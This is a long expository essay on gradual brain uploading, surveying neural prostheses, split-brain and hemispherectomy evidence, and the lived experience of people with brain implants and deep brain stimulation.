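In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to cells from a lobster's stomach circuit. They had isolated these cells in a way that impaired the normal rhythm. When the connection was the right strength, the living and electronic cells together produced the characteristic rhythm again. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes a related experiment in which Le Masson and colleagues connected artificial neurons to cells from the visual part of the thalamus. They showed how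 inhibition could cut the cortex off from the senses, much as happens in sleep.

Even one artificial neuron takes careful adjustment. *26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS\*2017)* (2017) includes a report on how living and model neurons usually work at different voltages and speeds. If the living cell swings between −60 and −20 millivolts and the model between −1 and 1, the signal from the cell to the model needs the conversion

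*V*(model) = 0.05 × *V*(cell) + 2

Time needs a similar correction, and making these adjustments by hand is slow and can damage the cells. *RTHybrid* presents open-source software for running such circuits and reports a test that connected a simulated neuron to living ones from a shore crab. The tools are improving, but most neurons in a brain have no known function that a researcher could check against a rhythm.

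### What each device replaced

The main experiments differ most in how much of the work the device did and in whether anything learned.

| Device | What it replaced | Subjects | Task | Time in use | What adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal device (Berger's team) | Signals from CA3 to CA1, blocked by a drug | Rats | Remembering which lever to avoid | Test sessions | Neither by design; engineers fitted the device in advance |
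| Hippocampal stimulation (Roeder and colleagues) | Nothing; it added to a working pathway | People with epilepsy | Recognising pictures | One day of testing | The patients' own tissue stored the memories |
| Cerebellar chip (Hogri and colleagues) | One learning circuit, disabled by anaesthesia | Three rats | Blinking at a sound | About 20 minutes each | The device |
| Cortical bridge (Guggenmos and colleagues) | A link between two areas, lost through injury | Rats | Reaching for food | At least two weeks | Probably the brain |
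| Electronic neuron (Szücs and colleagues) | A missing influence on a motor rhythm | Lobster nerve cells in a dish | Producing the rhythm | Limited by the survival of the tissue | Neither; researchers tuned the connection |

The bridge lasted the longest of the devices but did the least computation. The two that came closest to doing a missing circuit's work each handled one narrow task, for short periods.

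### Getting old memories into a new device

Hogri and colleagues compare the hippocampal and cerebellar devices to two kinds of amnesia. The hippocampal device reproduces what the circuit had already learned but cannot learn more, like a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The cerebellar chip can learn but starts with nothing, like a patient with retrograde amnesia, who has lost old memories. Neither device is a matched component, which would need to keep what the circuit had learned and continue learning.

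In medicine, the black-box approach has the same problem as Forste's chips for stroke patients, since the healthy tissue is usually gone by the time a patient needs the device. Few people would have electrodes implanted in case they fall ill later. Gradual uploading largely avoids this problem because a healthy patient could spend years with recording electrodes in place before a surgeon removed anything. During that time, the device could run alongside the tissue, predict its output and correct itself after each error.

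Like the language model trained on a diary, the device would have gaps wherever its recordings did, including any memory whose cue never came up. The patient could try to recall everything on purpose. Roeder's 2024 study aimed for at least 20 successful trials for each category of picture, with four seconds of recording from each. If 10,000 personal memories each needed the same amount, the total would be

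10,000 × 20 × 4 seconds = 800,000 seconds

or about 28 days at eight hours a day. That sounds manageable, but 20 trials produced unreliable patterns even for categories as broad as "animal". The patient would also have to know in advance which memories to recall, and many memories come back only when something prompts them.

Stimulation might supply some of the prompts. Song describes a patient whose doctors stimulated a pathway near the hippocampus to treat obesity and unexpectedly triggered vivid memories of the patient's life. The effect was repeatable. But nobody chose which memories came back, and such a result can't show how many others the same tissue held.

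The alternative is to relearn. A patient could teach the new device from diaries and photographs, with help from relatives, as one might teach someone with amnesia. This would restore facts about the past more easily than the experience of remembering it. Skills would have to be practised again, but a device with an adjustable learning speed might shorten that. Hogri's team set their chip to learn within about 60 trials, while a normal rat needs 300 to 500.

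The hippocampus may be easier to replace than the cortex without losing old memories. The patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of events after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby tissue, yet many of his other mental abilities survived. *Advances in neuroprostheses* explains that repeated activity between the hippocampus and the cortex gradually turns short-term traces in the hippocampus into long-term memories. A patient who received a hippocampal device that could learn might therefore keep many older memories, because the cortex would still hold them. At a later stage, the surgeon would have to remove that cortex as well. If the patient had not thought of a childhood friend while the device replacing the cortex was learning from it, the device might never copy that memory, and nobody could recover it after the tissue was removed.

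## Moving cognition to a device

No prosthesis performs human judgement, planning or language comprehension in place of the cortex. The man with ALS who spoke through an implant relied on language models to find the most likely words, but he decided what to say and understood the replies with his own brain. The hippocampal prosthesis helped patients recognise pictures but did not replace their thinking. Evidence about this stage therefore comes from people who stopped using an ability, and from people whose brains had been divided or reduced by surgery or disease.

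The proposals follow three routes. A person could hand tasks to external devices, join an artificial brain to the living one through the corpus callosum, or have small areas of cortex replaced one after another.

### Handing tasks to devices

In Axios' *The tricky business of improving human brains* (2019), Al Emondi of DARPA, the US military's research agency, suggested that people with brain implants could offload fast calculation, image recognition and repetitive tasks to a computer. Emondi wanted to augment the brain, but in gradual remapping, the same offloading would be the start of a transfer.

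*How to actually switch to an artificial body* describes later steps in which the recognition device would send a picture of an equation to the mathematics device, and a picture of an obstacle to the device that controls movement. The writer hopes the self would move to the devices along with the brain's functions, because he thinks the experience of being "I" is the sum of functions such as sensing, remembering and deciding.

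The weak point of replacing brain functions in stages is that a device can perform a function without containing anything about the person. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 for everybody, so two patients could swap calculators and never notice. The patients would have differed in how they worked out the answer, how sure they felt, and what the number reminded them of, but none of that enters the device when they stop doing sums.

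Judgement is different because the answer depends on who is judging. A device that chose a patient's friends or weighed up a job offer would have to learn from that patient's choices, and swapping it for another patient's device would matter. Moravec imagined a similar device in 1986, a computer worn like glasses that watches its owner for years and learns to anticipate every response. Eventually it can fool the owner's friends on the telephone, and after the owner's death it takes over in a mechanical body. Such a device would contain a great deal about the person, but it would have learned by imitation while the owner's brain went on working as before, so no cognition would have moved to the device.

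Clark and Chalmers (1998) make a better case for outsourcing cognition in *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, which he always carries, consults easily and trusts. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents count among his beliefs. By this standard, a device that a patient used constantly could be part of the patient's mind. But it could be part of that mind without being able to sustain it alone. If Otto died and the notebook survived, few people would think that Otto had survived in it.

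Some evidence suggests that people may become less skilled at a task after a device starts helping them with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. When working without the software, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

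*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports that, among 13 drivers retested after three years, those who had used GPS most over that time showed the steepest decline in spatial memory. The group is very small, but the result fits the ordinary experience that skills fade without practice.

Delegation may still be useful preparation. A patient who has given up mental arithmetic has less to lose when a surgeon replaces the tissue that performed it, and engineers have one fewer ability to copy. Moravec mentions a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, an old woman with dementia who writes a program to replace each ability as she loses it, hoping to finish before she dies. The programs keep her capable, but she has to write each one herself, and someone who had forgotten what an ability was like could hardly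 write its replacement.

### Recording from the corpus callosum

Moravec's second route from 1986 starts from an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres, and patients seem surprisingly normal afterwards. Moravec proposed making the same cut and connecting both severed ends to an external computer. At first the computer would only pass the signals across and record them. It would gradually learn to predict them, then begin to insert messages of its own and become part of the person's thinking. As the brain aged and failed, the computer would take over the lost functions, until the whole mind ran on it.

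In *Souls in Silicon*, Pohl and Moravec (1993) proposed inserting a comb into the corpus callosum instead of cutting it. Surgeons would slide the comb's 100,000 tines between the fibres in an eight-hour operation. Each tine would carry 100,000 contacts, for a total of 10 billion, or 20 for each of an estimated half a billion fibres. The computer, built into a helmet, could send signals strong enough to drown out the natural ones. They admit that the callosum does not directly reach the brainstem or the cerebellum, so the procedure might need more connections elsewhere.

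The cerebral cortex is a bigger problem. By the estimates behind the earlier fibre counts, only about one in 44 of the cortex's long-distance cells sends a fibre through the callosum. The computer would record only what the hemispheres send each other and would have to infer the rest. Moravec argues that the hemispheres work separately and use the callosum only when a task needs coordination. If he is right, the computer would miss much of a person's thinking because it never passes through the callosum.

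Taking over would be even harder. Suppose a patch of the left hemisphere dies, and the computer has learned to predict everything the patch sent to the right hemisphere. The computer could replace those signals, but the patch also sent signals to its neighbours on the left and to structures deeper in the brain. The computer has no connection to most of these, so it couldn't deliver the missing signals even if it could predict them.

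### An artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, avoids this difficulty by building the artificial brain first. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes his procedure in three steps.

Engineers first slice and scan a dead person's brain to map its wiring, then build a network of simulated spiking neurons with the same connections. The scan does not give the exact strength of each connection, so they estimate the strengths by training the network, for example on a lifetime's worth of video. If the network needs a body to learn, they give it a virtual one. Watanabe expects the trained network to have a "neutral" consciousness that belongs to nobody in particular.

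Surgeons then connect the network to a living patient. They cut the callosum and two smaller bundles that also join the hemispheres, and insert a flat chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue helps the cut fibres grow onto the chip and attach. The chip connects each of the patient's hemispheres to an artificial version of the opposite one.

Memory is the last function to be transferred. The patient recalls past events, some prompted by electrical stimulation, and each recollection should trigger matching activity in the artificial hemisphere, which then stores the memory. When the biological hemispheres eventually die, the patient should experience something like the epilepsy operation, with consciousness continuing in the two artificial halves. Engineers would then join the halves.

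All of this is theoretical. Watanabe thought in 2022 that the hardware might be ready in about a decade, and that tuning the network would be harder. The hardware may be more difficult than he hopes, because his plan requires hundreds of millions of cut fibres to regrow, and in the adult brain they normally regrow very little. His plan has one clear advantage over Moravec's, which is that the artificial hemisphere can do its own processing from the start, so it doesn't have to learn how to think from the signals in the callosum. It has to learn only what makes the patient different from other people, but that includes the patient's memories, which could have gaps, as they could with a hippocampal device.

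### How much callosum keeps the halves together

People with a fully cut callosum show what happens when the connection between the hemispheres fails. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the view and controls the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and neither hemisphere combines the two words into "hot dog".

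Bekir and colleagues tested three people whose callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. The researchers gave all four patients tasks that one hemisphere could do alone and others that required information to cross between hemispheres. They expected BT to pass the crossing tasks for vision, which the back of the callosum mainly serves, and to fail those for touch.

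| Task that needs both hemispheres | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT passed everything. The other three could show where they had been touched using the same hand (TJ was right 26 times out of 26) but not the opposite one. The tests were short, and not every result is clear-cut. NR got three of five objects right, which counts as a failure, although guessing would do that well only about once in 17 attempts.

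Brain scans support the finding. Santander, Bekir and colleagues report in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some of the callosum, even when only that centimetre was left. Only complete cuts disrupted the coordination across the whole brain. Michael Miller, who helped lead the research, told Fernandez that the team saw signs of unusual routes running from the front of the brain to the back, where the surviving fibres cross.

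Time to recover may have mattered as much as the fibres BT kept. Researchers first examined him almost six years after his operation, when he was 28, so he may have been disconnected at first and then recovered. Other patients with a similar remnant showed partial disconnection when tested within six months. Some of them may also have kept less of the callosum, and Bekir and colleagues suggest that there could be a threshold below which the brain cannot reroute its signals.

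The finding is somewhat encouraging for uploading. An artificial hemisphere might not need a contact on every fibre to work with a living one, though it would still need a great many. If BT's remnant measures 10 millimetres by 5 in cross-section, then at the usual density of 370,000 fibres per square millimetre it contains about 18.5 million. That is 7 per cent of the callosum and thousands of times more than any implant can record from. BT's hemispheres had also worked together for 22 years before the operation, so each was already adapted to the other's signals, and a new artificial hemisphere would lack that history.

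The result does not support Moravec's version. A few fibres may be enough to keep two working halves coordinated, but a computer that has to learn a whole mind from the callosum gets less information as the number of fibres falls.

### Seeing through the artificial half

Watanabe originally proposed the artificial hemisphere as a test of whether a machine can be conscious. According to the University of Tokyo page on his research, outside observation cannot settle the question, so people must connect a machine to their own brains and see for themselves. Suppose the device replaces the right hemisphere and receives the left half of a scene from a camera. If the person experiences that half, Watanabe concludes that visual consciousness has arisen in the device and joined the person's own.

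In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), Watanabe argues that if the device's connections copy the natural ones, any detailed experience of the left side must come from the device. Natural hemispheres do not send each other everything they see, he says, so the living hemisphere will not receive enough information to build a detailed picture of that side on its own. This is his answer to the objection that visual implants already make people see spots of light, yet nobody thinks the implant is conscious.

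This depends on what the callosum carries. *Parallel Wires* reports that information from the left and right sides of the view crosses in separate streams, each of which preserves which side it came from. A living hemisphere would therefore receive some signals about the device's half of the scene. The test needs to rule out the possibility that these signals are detailed enough to produce an experience of that half without the device's help.

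There is a deeper difficulty with the report. Let *X* be the object in front of the camera, *M* the signals that cross from the device, and *R* what the person says, using the living left hemisphere. If *X* can affect *R* only through *M*, then

information that *R* carries about *X* ≤ information that *M* carries about *X*

If a cat and a dog produce identical signals *M*, the person can't tell the experimenter which one is there, however vivid the experience in the device. Watanabe recognizes this and says that his ideal case, in which people can distinguish objects that produce identical signals, is "clearly violating the law of physics". He thinks something similar probably happens in every normal brain. His explanation is that consciousness lies in chaotic fluctuations, which spread from any local change through the whole system and which nobody could decode.

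That does not remove the problem. If the fluctuations alter what the person says, they are part of *M* and information has crossed, even if no experimenter can read it. If they don't, the person's words are not evidence of them. Watanabe also suggests an animal version, which would be easier to carry out. Researchers would replace the connections between two living hemispheres with an artificial link and filter out the fluctuations. If the animal could match objects on the left and right with the full link but not with the filtered one, this would support his hypothesis about fluctuations, but it would not show whether a machine was conscious.

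People also misreport what their own brains are doing. TJ, one of the patients with a complete cut, insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although that hand could point to every spot that was touched. When her right hand failed to copy a simple pattern of blocks, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then copied nearly all the patterns easily. In Watanabe's test, a person who said "I see the left side" from the speaking hemisphere could be sincere but wrong in the same way, so the experimenter would at least have to ask about details.

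Those details should come from a scene that the person's own eyes cannot see. Otherwise the person might be reporting what the original right hemisphere saw, since it would still be in the skull. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* suggests that some activity in the two hemispheres remains coordinated after a complete cut, probably through deeper structures.

### Replacing cortex with young tissue

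The third route removes small areas of cortex, with enough time between operations for the brain to adjust. Jean Hébert, who has taken it furthest, works with living cells. His goal is a younger biological brain rather than an upload, but his work relies on the same idea as gradual uploading, that memories and abilities can move into a new component while the person goes on living.

MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* describes Hébert's early experiments at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, in which he removed small sections of cortex from mice and injected embryonic cells into the gaps. For people, he plans to build pieces of immature cortex from stem cells. Once transplanted, these would finish developing, connect to the surrounding brain and be "ready to absorb and learn your information".

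ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious medical research, hired Hébert after he proposed a $110 million programme of animal experiments. The programme that followed is more modest. HHS, the US health department, announced it in July 2025 as a five-year effort to repair damage from strokes, injuries and diseases such as Alzheimer's. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* names Sophrosyne Biosciences as leader of the team carrying it out. In the same announcement, Hébert says that no existing technology can repair damaged cortex, restore its normal connections and recover its function.

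Grafts connect to the brain around them. *Neuronal Replacement in Stem Cell Therapy for Stroke* reviews experiments in which neurons grafted into damaged visual cortex responded to particular images. Huang (2026), in *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease*, reports on mice in which human grafts had sent fibres through the brain. But a neuron that responds to an image may contribute nothing to what the animal does. Quezada, Ward and colleagues (2023), from Hébert's own group, acknowledged in *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue* that transplanted circuits had yet to be shown to provide useful function to the host.

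Rusty Gage, a pioneer of neural transplants at the Salk Institute, made the same objection to MIT Technology Review. He said researchers had tried for years to transplant larger pieces of fetal brain into adult animals, with inconclusive results. "If it worked, we'd all be doing more of it," he said. An electronic component would be at a further disadvantage, because engineers would have to attach it to every fibre it needed, whereas young neurons grow their own connections.

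### Slow damage and sudden damage

Hébert's main evidence that memories can move is the case of a man with a benign brain tumour the size of an orange. The tumour had grown so slowly that his speech and behaviour never seemed to change, even after surgeons removed it. Hébert believes the man's memories had shifted elsewhere. But the tumour may have pushed healthy tissue aside without destroying it, as benign tumours often do, or the memories may never have been confined to that area.

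*Contrasting acute and slow-growing lesions* (Desmurget, Bonnetblanc and Duffau, 2007) compares the effects of strokes with those of low-grade gliomas, tumours that typically widen by only about 4 millimetres a year. A stroke in an area that controls speech or movement often causes severe and lasting disability. Many people with a glioma in the same area have a normal or nearly normal neurological examination when doctors find it, and surgeons can often remove large amounts of tissue without permanent harm. The paper attributes much of the difference to the tumour's slow growth, which gives other brain areas time to take over the affected area's functions gradually.

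Factors other than time probably contribute too. Gliomas grow among healthy cells, some of which keep working inside the tumour. Surgeons often keep the patient awake, stimulate the exposed brain and spare any spot where the current interrupts speech, so they remove the tissue that matters least. Strokes tend to affect older people with diseased blood vessels, and often destroy the fibres beneath the cortex as well. A routine examination can also miss mild problems with memory or planning, which are the abilities in question here.

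Animal experiments can separate the effect of time from these other differences, because the researcher decides how much tissue to remove and when. Stein, Rosen and colleagues (1969), in *Central Nervous System: Recovery of Function*, removed frontal cortex from both sides of rats' brains. Rats that lost both sides in one operation did badly on learning tasks, while rats that lost one side at a time, 30 days apart, performed about as well as rats with intact brains. Both groups lost the same tissue, so the interval between operations explains the difference in performance.

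Later studies found that whether staging helps depends on the area, the task and the length of the interval. They support a gap of at least weeks between operations, but nobody can calculate the right gap for human cortex, and the tumour evidence suggests that it could be very long. A spherical glioma that widened by 4 millimetres a year would occupy about 33 cubic centimetres after ten years, less than 3 per cent of a brain. Even a very good result at that pace and scale would not show what would happen to the rest of the brain.

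### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of the brain, usually in children with severe epilepsy. The outcomes of this operation, called hemispherectomy, help show how much the rest of the brain can take on. In *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004) found that most of the children changed little in intelligence. Of the 53 whose IQ could be compared before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points.

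In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. Their remaining hemispheres contained the usual brain networks, but the connections between those networks were stronger than in other people.

Living with half a brain impairs some abilities. In *With childhood hemispherectomy, one hemisphere can support—but is suboptimal for—word and face recognition* (2022), Granovetter, Robert and colleagues tested people who had had the operation in childhood on recognising faces and words, tasks that usually rely on opposite hemispheres. The patients averaged more than 80 per cent on both, whichever hemisphere they had kept, but did worse than people with two. The researchers suggest the cause is "neural crowding", in which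 the two abilities compete for the same tissue. Nearly all patients also permanently lose sight in one half of their field of view and most fine control of the fingers on one side.

Age makes a large difference to how well people recover from losing a hemisphere. In *Speech and Other Functions After Left (Dominant) Hemispherectomy*, Smith (1966) described a right-handed man of 47 whose surgeons removed his left hemisphere because of a tumour. At first he could say little apart from isolated words and oaths, though he understood more. He improved over the following months but remained badly impaired. A young child who loses the same hemisphere usually learns to talk. The children's damaged hemispheres had also often worked poorly for years, so some abilities had probably moved to the other hemisphere before the operation. A healthy adult who volunteered for uploading would have neither advantage.

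### Why spare tissue runs out

When a patient recovers from a glioma or a hemispherectomy, other brain tissue has taken over the abilities. A surgeon who replaced a piece of cortex with a device and saw the patient recover could easily credit the device. If the patient still spoke normally with the device switched off, the neighbouring tissue would be producing the speech. Nothing would have been uploaded, and the brain would have less spare capacity for the next stage.

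A simple model shows how this could mislead everyone for a long time. Suppose that work is spread evenly over the cortex, that surgeons have replaced a fraction *f* of it, and that the devices do a share *d* of the work the lost tissue did. The remaining tissue has to do the rest, so its load compared with normal is

load = (1 − *df*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

| Share of lost work done by devices | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 90% replaced | 99% replaced |
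|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a tenth of the cortex has been replaced, a patient with useless devices looks almost the same as one with perfect devices, because the remaining cortex can take on 11 per cent more work. If the devices do four fifths of the work of the tissue they replace, the patient might still seem healthy past the halfway point and then decline quickly. Only devices that do all the work avoid this. Problems could appear earlier in a real brain, where work is spread unevenly and some areas have much less spare capacity than others.

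The post on gradual remapping overlooks this limit. Paralysis, the loss of a hemisphere and severe shrinkage of the brain need not end consciousness, and the post combines the three to suggest that a self might need only a small part of a brain, including perhaps a quarter of the frontal lobes. A commenter replied that the savings do not add up this way. Someone survives the loss of a hemisphere because the other one rewires itself, and a shrunken brain has less tissue available for rewiring. The commenter compared this to compressing an artificial neural network, where two methods that each halve the network's size may not reduce it to a quarter when combined, since both remove some of the same redundancy.

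Spacing out the operations therefore helps the patient recover but can hinder the transfer, because it gives the neighbouring tissue as much time to adapt as it gives the device. Even a device that had trained alongside the original tissue would have to take over that tissue's work before the neighbouring tissue did.

### Brain models built from parts

A device that did the work of a piece of cortex from its first day would leave the neighbouring tissue much less to take over. Brain models built from separate parts could be one source of such devices. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) presented Spaun, a simulation with 2.5 million spiking neurons. It takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Different groups of its neurons model the visual cortex, the basal ganglia, working memory and other parts, and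 together they perform eight tasks, such as remembering a list or completing a pattern.

Each group has defined inputs and outputs, which an engineer would need in order to remove it and connect it to something else. But the groups were designed to work with one another, so a particular person's frontal cortex could not use the signals that Spaun's visual part sends. Nor is the model based on any particular person. Watanabe's proposal has a milder form of the same problem, since his network would begin with the wiring of a dead stranger's brain.

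Engineers would have to adjust such a model against recordings from the patient to turn it into a matched component, as Berger's team did for one connection in the rat hippocampus. A model with roughly the right structure should need fewer recordings than a black box, because its wiring rules out many incorrect versions. Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, likewise treats the wiring as a starting point for training. Nobody has yet fitted one of these models closely enough to replace a piece of one person's cortex, and nobody knows which recordings would be enough to check a model of judgement or planning.

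## How people adjust to living with implanted devices

A patient who went through all these stages would live with devices for decades, and could pass every test of movement and memory while feeling that someone else was doing the moving and remembering. The nearest evidence comes from people whose implants assist or monitor the brain without replacing any of it. There are few such people. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* counted 80 people with implanted interfaces across 112 studies, and fewer than a fifth of those studies assessed clinical outcomes.

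### Ownership and agency

Ownership is the feeling that something is part of me, and agency is the feeling that I did something. When a doctor taps a knee and the leg kicks, the patient feels that the leg is theirs but did not decide to kick. Someone playing a video game makes a character jump without feeling that its legs are part of their body. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports that the two feelings involve largely separate brain areas, although one part of the premotor cortex is active in both.

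Researchers usually measure ownership with a questionnaire. People rate statements such as "the hand felt like my own", along with control statements that have nothing to do with ownership. As *Measuring embodiment* explains, the control statements reveal who is suggestible or simply agreeable. One way to score the answers is

ownership = average rating of ownership statements − average rating of control statements

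The score is the rating for the ownership statements minus the rating for the control statements, so a person who rates them 6 and 5 out of 7 scores 1, while a person who rates them 5 and 1 scores 4.

There are also indirect tests, and *Prosthetic embodiment* lists several, including whether people sweat when something threatens the artificial hand. These tests can mislead. In the rubber hand illusion, a researcher strokes a visible fake hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, until the fake one seems to belong to the person. In *The rubber hand illusion is a fallible method to study ownership of prosthetic limbs*, Zbinden and Ortiz-Catalan (2021) tried a version of this on four amputees, using nerve stimulation for the touch. None experienced the illusion, perhaps because the stimulation felt like tapping and the usual method relies on stroking.

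The simplest way to measure a person's sense of agency is to ask them whether they produced a movement. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a man whose spinal injury had paralysed his hands. An implant in his motor cortex detected which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrodes on his forearm made the muscles carry it out. In some trials the researchers reversed the result, so that his hand closed when he tried to open it. A virtual hand on a screen hid his real one, which let them reverse what he saw and what he felt separately. After each trial he said whether he had produced the movement.

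| What he saw | What he felt | Trials in which he said he did it |
|---|---|---:|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Reversed | As intended | 69% |
| As intended | Reversed | 52% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 8% |

What he felt counted for more than what he saw, which is another reason to give an artificial limb good sensors.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure based on people's tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time when they meant to act. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, found a similar effect between an intention and the movement itself. A man with the same kind of implant watched a dot circle a clock face and reported where it was when he intended to move, or when his hand moved. His reports were all early, so the gaps between them matter more than the times themselves. When he intended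 a movement and the equipment withheld it, he placed the intention 796 milliseconds before the moment his hand would have moved. When the equipment moved his hand without any intention, he placed the movement 355 milliseconds before it happened. The gap between these reports was 441 milliseconds, but it shrank to 71 milliseconds when intention and movement occurred together.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the trials in which what the man saw conflicted with what he felt. His answers depended partly on the phase of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before his hand moved. This result comes from only one man, though the team found a related pattern in scalp recordings from healthy volunteers. If it holds for other people, a replacement motor cortex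 that sent the right commands without the right rhythm might leave the patient moving normally but feeling less responsible for the movement.

### Who felt restored and who felt estranged

Users of motor interfaces often describe the device as part of themselves, sometimes very soon after they start using it. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people who used brain–computer interfaces for medical reasons. *Consent in flux* quotes one, Nicole, who thought the robotic arm "became my arm" on the second day of training. She began to say that she had moved, rather than that the arm had. Another user got cross with themselves when the system issued a wrong command, and assumed that poor concentration was to blame.

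*Consent in flux* treats this self-blame as a sign that the device has become part of the person. It is also a practical problem, because engineers rely on patients to report the decoder's mistakes, and a patient who takes the blame for them won't report them.

Other users cannot tell whether they or the device made a mistake. In *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, Gilbert quotes a man who said that movement through his implant felt more natural the more he used it. But sometimes the system moved without his command, which he found jarring, and he would ask himself, "Did I think that?"

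Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who speaks through an implant, gives the fullest account of daily life with one in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card). He writes that he once depended on someone to translate for him in near silence, and that only a tiny part of what he wanted to express came across. Now he reads to his seven-year-old daughter, who cannot remember him talking naturally, and helps with problems at school. He finds his routine with the device "a little boring" to explain, which he takes as a good sign, and he cannot imagine life without it. He also mentions his wife's unpaid work every morning starting the computers, cleaning the skin around the sockets in his head and plugging him in.

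Harrell's interface changed along with him. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 months of joint design, with check-ins twice a week and surveys every six months. Few patients will get that much attention. Harrell's experience shows what a good match between person, device and support team can do, but it would be rash to expect the same result for most patients.

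The enthusiasts also get more publicity. *Recognizing Brain Pioneering as Hard Work* notes that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, gave more than 24 interviews in the three months after his operation.

A trial of a seizure-warning implant produced a wider range of reactions. The device, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista, recorded activity from the brain's surface without stimulating the brain. It learned each patient's patterns and sent a forecast to a handheld unit, which warned of a likely seizure with lights and sounds. Fifteen Australians with epilepsy received it. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of them, five in person for about an hour each and one by email.

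Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One of them, Patient 6, said the device had seemed "like an alien at first", but in time "it was me, it became me". She could bathe and bake safely, and felt that nothing could stop her. Patient 4 ignored the device's warnings and carried on as before. Patient 3 became depressed. She had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the unit, which was "always beeping and always red", was a constant reminder that she was ill.

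Six interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, and people who agree to be interviewed may feel more strongly than those who decline. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that two of the six people's sense of self had changed. *Narrative Devices* objects that this view is too narrow, because information about one's own body can alter a person's life story without any dramatic feeling of becoming someone else. That seems right, and it matters for uploading. The implant only supplied a forecast, yet the same kind of forecast left one woman feeling free and another devastated. The difference came largely from how each already saw her illness, which no test of the device would have revealed.

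### Whether deep brain stimulation changes personality

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Doctors mainly use DBS to reduce the tremor, stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. It provides the best available evidence about implants that act on mood and motivation, and researchers disagree about whether it changes people's personalities.

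There is no serious doubt that stimulation can affect mood. Gilbert's slides describe a case from 1999 in which stimulation through one electrode contact made a woman with Parkinson's cry and say she no longer wished to live. Her depression lifted within 90 seconds after the current was switched off. Stimulation through other contacts did not have this effect.

Longer-lasting changes can be just as striking. *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023) describes a man whose movement improved with deep brain stimulation but who became manic and megalomaniacal. The Dutch doctors who reported the case in 2004 could find no setting that improved his movement without causing mania. He was bedridden with the stimulator off, and he chose to keep it on and live in a psychiatric ward. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*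 (Pugh, 2020) cites reports of hypersexuality in some patients and greater apathy in others.

The best systematic evidence on this side comes from a study by Pham and colleagues, which *Becoming more oneself?* summarises. Forty people with Parkinson's completed personality questionnaires before surgery and again three months later. On average, they had become more impulsive and less persistent. Close relatives also thought the patients had become worse at considering consequences before acting, but the patients themselves reported no change in this.

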